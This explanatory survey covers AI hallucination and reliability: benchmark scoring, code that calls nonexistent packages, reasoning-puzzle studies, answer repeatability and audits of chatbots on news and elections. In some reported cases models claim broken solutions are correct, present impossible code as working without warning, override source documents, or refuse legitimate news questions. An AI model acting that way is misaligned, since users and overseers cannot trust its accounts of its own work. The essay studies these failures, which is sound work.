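Fable's hallucination rate of 69% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it fails to answer correctly, not among all questions. This rate can rise as a model improves. If Fable learned the answers to the ten questions in each hundred that it now leaves open or answers partially, it would be right 78% of the time and still wrong 22% of the time, but its hallucination rate would be 100%. A model can also have a low rate but know few of the answers. On the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions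 correctly.

Net score and hallucination rate are easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its net score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a lower hallucination rate, at 4%.

### How large should the penalty be?

A model can still raise its net score with some guesses. The one-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A guess that is 51% likely to be right may be good enough for a pub quiz, but not for a lawyer checking a filing deadline.

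Which model ranks first also depends on the penalty. The table shows the two scores recalculated from the shares above, assuming the models' answers stay the same.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy alone) | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 (AA-Omniscience) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

A model might abstain more if it knew that errors were heavily penalized, but AA-Omniscience does not state the penalty in its instructions. Jackson and colleagues worry that deducting one point per error is too harsh, because a model that refused every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested. They suggest deducting half a point instead, which would put Fable and Carbon practically level. A larger penalty seems more justified for medical or legal questions, but it would rank a model that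 refused every question even higher. This is a reason to publish accuracy beside the net score, as Artificial Analysis does.

### Why scores from the two versions do not compare

When AA-Omniscience appeared, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8. Carbon's 54 a year later isn't directly comparable, because the benchmark has changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, v1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy to separate the models, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. It also changed the grader from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

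Most models score lower on v1.1 than on the original. Real progress is therefore probably larger than 49 points, but its size can't be calculated from these two numbers. A fair comparison would test old and new models on the same questions.

The company also removed 600 questions it had published in 2025. Public questions can end up in training data, and a model that has memorised the answers will look more knowledgeable than it is. For v1.1, the company published a new sample and kept the rest private. Across 86 models at launch, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991. If a later model does much better on the public sample than on the private questions, memorisation is a likely explanation.

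Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, which overtook Carbon on Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The ranking is weak evidence of how often the model fabricates, because the index combines nine tests and the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate accounts for only 5% of it, half the weight of AA-Omniscience accuracy.

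### Faithfulness to a supplied document

A model that summarises a contract can invent a clause without getting any fact about the wider world wrong, and AA-Omniscience would not detect this error. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) calls such errors "faithfulness hallucinations" and describes a common automated check, in which a model trained to compare statements tests each claim in the output against the source.

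Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal AI company Harvey, tests faithfulness in legal work. AI agents receive source documents and must produce finished legal documents for 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. Three judges grade the work on each task against a list of criteria. The task's score is the share of judges who pass the work on every criterion, but it drops to zero if a check against the sources finds a material hallucination, such as a citation of a nonexistent contract clause.

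This rule is closer than a one-point penalty to how a court or client would treat the memo, since one invented clause can make the rest worthless. However, the resulting score is not a hallucination rate, because a task can score zero when the agent overlooks a legal issue as well as when it invents something.

How well a judge can detect fabrications depends heavily on whether it has the source. Surge AI's benchmark GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents. In Artificial Analysis' version, the judge receives the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. It can check whether the answer contains a required figure, but it may miss an invented detail that no criterion covers.

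Neither test isolates the conflict in the earlier example about Google, where the supplied text gives one founding year and the model gives another. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) isolates it by asking 19 models to summarise, in one sentence, documents whose claims either confirm or oppose what the models would expect from general knowledge. A model that summarises the confirming documents faithfully but alters the opposing ones can summarise, but is overriding the text. One prompt simply requests a summary, another tells the model to think first about what the document claims, and a third tells it to report only what the document states. The paper argues that alignment training, which is meant to make models more helpful and truthful, causes them to override documents. If so, training a model not to make false statements about the world could make it summarise texts that contain them less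 reliably.

### Code for things that do not exist

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy, whereas programmers usually test AI-written code on tasks that have a solution. The right response to these requests was to point out the problem. Some were impossible in theory. One asked for an exact count of the different items in a stream of any length, using a fixed amount of memory, which cannot work because the program has to remember which items it has already seen. Others named a nonexistent function, programming language feature or package (ready-made code that developers download from a public registry).

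The researchers classify an error as an ordinary bug if a perfect debugger could fix it without changing what the code relies on, and as a hallucination otherwise. For example, a sorting program that stops one item too early has a bug, but a call to a nonexistent function is a hallucination because the programmer must replace the function with one that exists.

The study, published in September 2026, tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models produced ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests, with rates for individual models ranging from 23% to 90%. They refused 31% of the requests, and the other 15% of responses were acceptable for other reasons, such as correcting a misspelled package name. The study also included 91 similar requests that did have a solution, to check whether the models refused those too. Only one of the 1,547 responses to these was a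 wrongful refusal.

Larger models did much better on theoretical impossibilities, but improved less on invented names. The table shows the share of requests that led to a hallucination. Model size is in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent packages, functions and features | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only |
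|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The pattern fits the theory of arbitrary facts. Textbooks explain repeatedly why certain programs are impossible, and a model can apply that explanation to a new case. But a model can't tell from the spelling of a sensible package name whether anyone has published it. The models were good at spotting names that looked wrong, and went along with a misspelled package in only 14% of cases, compared with 94% for a correctly spelled but fictional JavaScript package. They also hallucinated more when the request sounded like routine work. The rate was 64% for examples meant for internal documentation and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language.

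Most hallucinations came without a warning. In 66% of them the model presented the code as if nothing were wrong, and in 13% it solved a different problem without saying so. In 19% it warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates gave such warnings in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. These shares are approximate because the AI judge and the human labellers agreed on the type of behaviour in only 67% of the cases they compared, although they agreed on whether a response was a hallucination in 94%.

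A warning is useful because running the code does not always reveal the problem. Almost half of the hallucinations would fail when a developer tried to install or run the code. Another 43% used only real components and would run, but a comment or explanation falsely claimed that the code did something impossible.

Invented package names are also a security risk. Public registries let people publish code under any unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. A developer who follows the model's installation instructions then installs the attacker's code. Checking every suggested package against the registry exposes names that nobody has registered. But a registered name may still belong to an attacker or an unrelated project, so the developer also has to check who published the package and what it does.

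The 94% figure mostly measures how readily a model accepts a false premise, because in most of these tests the user had already named the fictional package and the model went along with it. It is not the chance that a model will recommend a fictional package. On the requests that had a solution, the models hallucinated in about 5% of responses. That rate is probably closer to ordinary use, though these requests were also written to resemble the impossible ones. The study did not include the leading commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so its averages do not describe them.

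### What hallucination tests measure

The two benchmarks treat hedged answers in opposite ways. On AA-Omniscience, an answer that admits ignorance and then offers a guess is graded as not attempted. Dasu and colleagues count a model that doubts a package exists and then writes code for it as hallucinating. Both choices are defensible, since a reader can discount a doubtful name, but a developer in a hurry may copy the code and ignore the caveat. Counting only confident fabrications would lower the 54% in the code study to about 36% (54% × 66%).

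In October 2026, Kim and colleagues argued that many hallucination tests combine failures that need different remedies. They rephrased each question up to 30 times and varied the instructions and text-generation settings. They classified an error as a semantic illusion if some rewording corrected it, and as a confabulation if it persisted. If the model never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once, they recorded uncertainty instead.

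The researchers classified the errors of two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When the instructions also allowed "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed. Much of what looks like persistent fabrication may therefore come from instructions that don't allow the model to express uncertainty.

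Kim and colleagues then retested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty gave an average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.61 to replies that openly expressed uncertainty, 0.54 to confabulations and 0.43 to semantic illusions. Scores varied widely between methods, so the exact ranking is less certain than the averages suggest. Still, a detector can score well by flagging replies such as "I'm not sure", where a reader would already notice the uncertainty. When the models were allowed to say "I don't know", the seven methods missed half of the remaining confabulations.

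The same seven methods were just as uneven at correcting errors. They fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations, which suggests that they often did not supply the information the model lacked.

A thirty-first rewording of a question might produce the right answer, which would change the error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, so the count of confabulations is only an upper limit on missing knowledge. The two kinds of error also look the same to an ordinary user, who asks a question once, even if an engineer would fix them differently.

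AA-Omniscience separates abstentions from wrong answers, which was one of the critics' demands. But it asks a model each question only once, in one wording, so its results can't show how many of Fable's 22 wrong answers per hundred would have been right with a different wording.

### The limits of benchmark scores

Benchmark designers choose hard questions because easy ones do not separate good models from better ones. Scores on such questions cannot establish that even the best models are far from consistently reliable, as Tom's Hardware concluded from Carbon's score of 54, though that may be true. Most scores fell between the two versions of AA-Omniscience only because the questions were selected for difficulty. In the code study, the request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes and the model only 15%, so a different set of requests could change the overall rate more than a different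 set of models would.

Jackson and colleagues add that all their questions are in English and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so a hospital in Brazil that wants to know how a model handles Portuguese questions about local drug rules would learn little from the ranking. They also warn that questions written by GPT-5 may suit the wording of OpenAI's own models.

AA-Omniscience also switches search off, although many people use chatbots with a search tool, which could find the heating value of coal coke in an official table. Artificial Analysis argues that memory is worth testing because a model needs some knowledge to search well. A model that does not recognise "MCP" as the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software, may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve useless pages. That is a good reason to test memory,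 but researchers still have to measure the error rate of a chatbot with search on the live product.

Automated graders introduce errors too. The instructions for the original AA-Omniscience grader include an example in which "100.2 million" is graded correct when the key is "100 million", and another in which "28.1 million" is graded only partially correct when the key is 28, because it gives more detail than necessary. These inconsistencies probably affect few answers, but they can matter when two models' scores are a point apart. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the graders for its overall index in August 2026 and attributed the slight rise in scores that followed to more robust grading.

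No benchmark in this group includes a person who reads the answer and decides whether to act on it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises the possibility that people will stop checking once AI is right often enough. A model that is wrong 5% of the time could then do more damage than one that is wrong 22% of the time but whose users check everything.

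## Controlled tests of reasoning and consistency

Language models also make mistakes that a search tool would not prevent, because the question already contains everything they need. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the rules of a puzzle in which two actors and their two agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two people. No actor may be with the other actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. On the third crossing of its solution, the model put the first actor on the same bank as the second agent, with the first agent on the other side. It then called the solution correct and claimed that the rule had never been broken.

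This is a reasoning failure, in which the information is available but a step goes wrong. AA-Omniscience can't measure such failures because it tests for facts that a model either has or lacks. Researchers study them by keeping the necessary information the same and changing something else, such as the wording, the names and numbers, or the number of steps. They can also ask the same question again.

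### Changing the wording but not the logic

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by some of the same Apple researchers, applied this design to school mathematics. It turned word problems into templates, so that a question about Anna's 12 apples could become one about Omar's 17 and still be solved the same way. Scores fell when only the numbers changed, which suggests that the models relied partly on familiar examples.

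A model may know the original wording because the question was in its training data, a problem known as contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in MMLU, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They searched the web for 513 of the questions, and for 13.8% of these, the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences.

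They then took 100 questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One version paraphrased the question. The other described the key people or things indirectly, for example by calling Napoleon "the emperor defeated at Waterloo". Six models answered all three versions: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B. Their average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

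| Subject | Original | Indirect version | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63.5% | 43.7% | 19.8 |
| Ethics | 61.5% | 41.6% | 19.8 |
| Computer science | 67.7% | 54.1% | 13.5 |
| Biology | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 |
| Mathematics | 41.6% | 36.5% | 5.1 |
| History | 82.3% | 80.2% | 2.1 |

The drops in law and ethics are large, but each subject had only about 17 questions, so a drop of 19.8 points amounts to three or four questions per model. The results by subject imply an average of 66.0% on the originals, not 61.5%, and the paper does not explain the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the originals, close to random guessing, which may indicate a fault in the set-up. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, scored 8.9 points higher on them.

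Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the drops to contamination, but the evidence for this is weak. Neither law nor the ethics subject is among the 15 subjects with the most web matches, so they rely on neighbouring subjects such as accounting and philosophy. An indirect description also adds a step, since the model must work out who or what it refers to. The study is better evidence that these older models were sensitive to wording than that they had memorised the test.

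Average scores can also hide how many individual answers change. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right before rewording and 78 after, it may have lost two correct answers, or lost ten and gained eight. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rephrased factual and mathematical questions and found that overall accuracy usually changed only modestly, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. The models often answered at least one version correctly, so they seem to have had the knowledge but not retrieved it every time. These errors resemble the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues described.

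### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, which generate many intermediate steps before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. A program checked each solution, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

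Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models generated less reasoning, though they had room for more. Adding the standard algorithm to the prompt made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models could not reason in a general way beyond a certain complexity.

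In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiments did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. At about ten tokens per move, an output limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not for much larger puzzles. Some of the river crossings were impossible, because a boat for three people cannot carry six or more pairs across under the rules, yet the models scored zero on them. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He conceded that he ran too few trials for a firm result.

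The criticism of the impossible puzzles was justified. Shojaee and colleagues' revised version leaves out crossings with six or more pairs, as well as Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. The model reliably solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

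Output limits explain much less. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before reaching them, and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much output they had left. But in the eight-disk puzzle, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and stopping early does not explain an illegal move. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had Gemini attempt the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks. In the Tower of Hanoi tests in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer reached the token limit, so truncation could not explain those failures either.

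The remaining disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. The models could write the method as code but could not carry out hundreds of moves themselves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues argue that letting the models use tools would defeat the purpose of the test, just as software would in an exam on integration by hand. That is fair if the aim is to study the model alone, but someone who needs the answer would do better to let the model run code.

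### Newer models on long calculations

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on a different puzzle, which uses a hidden circuit made of a list of rules. Each rule takes three of twelve bits and outputs 1 if all three are 1. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of its active rules output 1. The model receives the first part of the list and 32 rows of data, and must find the next rule. To do so, it has to work out and remove the known rules' contribution to each row.

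On average, half of the known rules are active in each row, so with 127 known rules, a model that checks all 32 rows must apply about 64 rules to each. That is roughly 2,000 small operations, and a single error can reverse a row's result.

| Known rules | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
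| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

(Server errors prevented four of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts with code at 255 rules.)

Random guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts, so at 255 rules the models alone did no better than chance. The prompts contained the same information with and without code, so missing knowledge cannot be the reason. Running the code was essential. Two smaller models had just solved one step with a program, but when they could still see the program and no longer run it, they got at most 0.4% of the next steps right.

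Koplow and colleagues also mention that OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. If the proof is correct, an AI system has solved a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations. Leading models failed at long but elementary bookkeeping in the same year, so describing AI as "good at mathematics" is too broad to predict either result.

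Models show similar gaps on commonsense questions. On *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on illusions about quantity and counting but 73% on questions with an unstated physical constraint. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning had the lowest score on questions about negations and exceptions, 47%. GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model that came last in many other categories, had the highest score on those questions, 73%.

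### Why models miscount letters

The question "How many Rs are there in strawberry?" became a popular example of a simple task that chatbots got wrong. The usual explanation is tokenisation. If "strawberry" is split into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", the model receives three numbers and must have learned which letters each one stands for to count the Rs.

Tokenisation makes counting letters harder but not impossible. The number of Rs in a word is the sum of the Rs in its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. As *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, the vocabulary of tokens is finite, so a model could in principle store the letter counts for each token and add them up. Models averaged 50.3% on *CharBench* (2025), a test of tasks involving individual characters. Their success at counting depended more on how often the letter occurred than on how the tokeniser split the word.

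Some small models seem to do little counting. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), open models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models answered most words with the same number, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

Leading commercial models now answer the strawberry question correctly, but in November 2025 ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still failed on variants of it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that Gemini answered incorrectly when the word had an extra R and the question included a distracting remark in parentheses. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question, so a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can count letters in other words.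 These examples came from deliberate attempts to trip up the models and can't be used to estimate an error rate, and later models may do better. A short program can count letters exactly, so the weakness matters most when a chatbot answers without running code.

### Reliability over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that any error ruins the task. A task of $t$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^t$. With 99% success per step, 100 steps succeed with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so nearly two in three attempts fail. The longest task that succeeds with probability $s$ has about

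$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps.

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude optimistically from this formula that a gain in accuracy too small to notice on a short test can make much longer tasks possible. They also tested whether its assumptions hold. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of getting every total right fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that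 would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 dropped further, even in larger models. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. In a separate test of how many steps a model could execute in one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432. The simple formula can therefore overestimate accuracy when errors lead to further errors, or underestimate it when a model notices and corrects them.

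METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. If the error rate were constant, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon, as in the table. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's March 2025 study, found a wider gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was about an hour and whose 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Someone who needed that model to succeed four times out of five could therefore give it only much shorter tasks than its headline figure suggested. Horizons have since grown quickly, and METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so the size of the gap for the newest models is uncertain.

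### Asking the same question again

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that greater capability does not guarantee greater reliability, so testers should measure the two separately. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that agents' success rate can fall from 60% on one run to 25% when eight runs must all succeed. If every run had an independent 60% chance of success, agents would succeed on all eight only $0.6^8$, or about 1.7%, of the time. Because the actual rate was much higher, the agents were probably dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

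Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, measured how often models change their answers to identical requests. He built 70 requests from public US Food and Drug Administration documents on blood glucose meters. For each, the model had to judge whether the documents met a requirement, answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", and quote its evidence. He sent each request five times a day for two days to seven commercial models, each through two services. On the first day, ten of the 14 combinations of model and service changed their answer to at least one request.

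| Model and service | Requests with a changed answer (of 70) | Requests with changed evidence (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 |

One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. Asked five times whether this requirement was met, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. The two definite answers cited different experiments in the same document. A reviewer who asked only once would not have seen that the answer varied.

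Some of this variation is deliberate, because chatbots usually choose at random among likely tokens. Setting the temperature to 0 should make a model always choose the most likely token, but eight of the 14 combinations did not accept that setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted it and still changed its answer to four requests through Anthropic's own service. Rounding also causes variation, because computers round as they add and the order of the additions can slightly alter the result. That order depends on which other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

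Suzuki tested this explanation with Google's open model Gemma 4, sending requests from eight sources at once. With software that removes the effect of other requests, each request produced the same output every time, across 350 outputs. Without it, the output varied for 58 of the 70 requests, and the answer itself changed for five. The test measured repeatability, not accuracy. Suzuki has an interest in the result because his company built the repeatable system he compares with the commercial services, but this experiment changed only one setting on one server.

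Contradictions may be less common in everyday advice. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions about online security and privacy to five models ten times each. Depending on the model, the answers were broadly consistent for 90% to 97% of questions. That standard allows some disagreement, however, and even highly rated answers could conflict. According to one answer from Claude 4.7, HTTPS, the secure connection used by most websites, guarantees both encryption and a check of the site's domain, but according to another, it guarantees only encryption.

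Such changes barely show in total scores. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which tested knowledge of a project-management method, models' scores varied by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points over five runs. According to the paper, a model can also be consistently wrong, for example when it misreads restrictive wording in a question, and a user who asks again might take the repeated answer as confirmation.

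## Audits of the chatbots people use

Audits measure errors in the products that people use, many of which can search the web. In June 2026, for instance, researchers asked six chatbots, in English and Spanish, how an Arizona voter can correct a mail ballot when officials can't verify the signature. Every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave an outdated deadline of five business days after Election Day. A temporary state law allows only five calendar days in 2026. Election Day is Tuesday 3 November, so the correct deadline is Sunday 8 November and the outdated one is Tuesday 10 November. A voter who relied on the outdated deadline and acted on Monday 9 November would be too late.

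### How an audit works

The Arizona question comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation. The researchers asked six models 200 questions in two languages, which gave 2,400 answers. Each of ten US states had 20 questions: seven standard ones on matters such as registration and identification, eight on the state's own rules, and five built on false or disputed claims. Current and former election officials advised on what voters ask. The researchers switched web search on and asked each question in a new conversation.

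The researchers used official sources to write a full answer to each ordinary voting question, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes in the law. A language model compared the chatbots' answers with this key and flagged possible errors. Seven analysts then gave each answer one of four grades: accurate and complete, incomplete or unclear, outdated, or inaccurate. They also regraded a sample of 300 answers to check how consistent their grading was.

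Other auditors choose different questions and graders. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded chatbots' answers about the news. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran two tests in 2026. In one, published in August (Full Fact, 2026), its staff asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. In the other, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checks whether chatbots repeat false claims, as in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

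Two more audits tested chatbots on the US midterm elections of November 2026. For the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR, the US public radio network, reported the results on 2 November, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's story. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, graded answers for accuracy, bias and choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

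*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a test by Saturn, a UK company that supplies AI to financial advice firms. The medical journal *BMJ Open* published an audit of chatbots' answers to health questions in April 2026.

| Audit | Date of testing | Products | Answers | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (EBU and BBC) | 2025, published in October | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | More than 3,000 | At least one significant issue | 45% |
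| False news claims (NewsGuard) | January 2026 | 11 chatbots | Answers about 10 claims | Repeating the claim | More than 28% |
| Online fakes (Full Fact) | Five months, published in August 2026 | Several chatbots | — | A major error | 39 errors |
| General and civic questions (Full Fact) | July to September 2026 | 5 chatbots | Daily answers to 22 questions | Shortcomings on five criteria, such as accuracy and timeliness | Often accurate, with recurring errors |
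| Voting (ISD, de la Fuente and colleagues) | June 2026 | 6 models | 1,800, plus 600 on disputed claims | Anything short of accurate and complete | 29% in English, 45% in Spanish |
| Voting (IFPG, Bot Mutiny) | October 2026 | 7 chatbots | — | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Elections (Forum AI, Bloomberg Government) | Published in May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Part of a set of more than 3,100 questions | A fault in accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
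| Health (*BMJ Open*) | February 2025 | Chatbots of that date | 250 | A "problematic" answer | 49.6% |
| Money (Saturn, Randall) | Published in September 2026 | 17 current models | More than 10,000 | Any required element missing or wrong | 57% |

### News

The 45% of answers with significant issues in the EBU and BBC study includes many whose facts may have been right. Library Learning Space reports that 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, though an answer could have both. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, but this was largely because of its sourcing, so 76% is not the rate at which it misinformed people.

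The journalists wanted more from a chatbot than correct facts. The EBU's companion toolkit also lists invented links, an overconfident tone and refusals to answer legitimate news questions as faults. AA-Omniscience does not penalize refusals, but someone who asks what happened in parliament yesterday can reasonably expect an answer.

The study was the second round of research that the BBC had begun earlier in 2025, and it found some improvement since the first round. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the companies had replaced many of the models behind these products, so the figure describes the chatbots of 2025.

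In more recent tests, reported in August, Full Fact counted 39 major errors over five months, some on claims it had already debunked in print. Publishing a correction therefore does not ensure that chatbots will get the claim right. The count cannot be converted to an error rate without the total number of answers.

The daily benchmark found less serious problems. Full Fact got accurate answers to many of its 22 questions, and no model repeated the central falsehoods around its more sensitive civic topics. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, lists the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Most errors involved facts that change. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as the UK's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the current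 weekly payment for asylum seekers, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

A chatbot can have the right data and still give a wrong answer. On 4 August, Full Fact asked Gemini how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July to get 12,210. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August.

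Repeating the questions also revealed errors that appeared only on some days. When asked what year England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

### False claims in the question

Results vary far more when auditors ask about false claims. NewsGuard (2025) reported in September that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. In its January 2026 audit, the figure was more than 28%. But when de la Fuente and colleagues put disputed election claims to their six models, the models affirmed the claim in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones, and refuted it in about nine out of ten.

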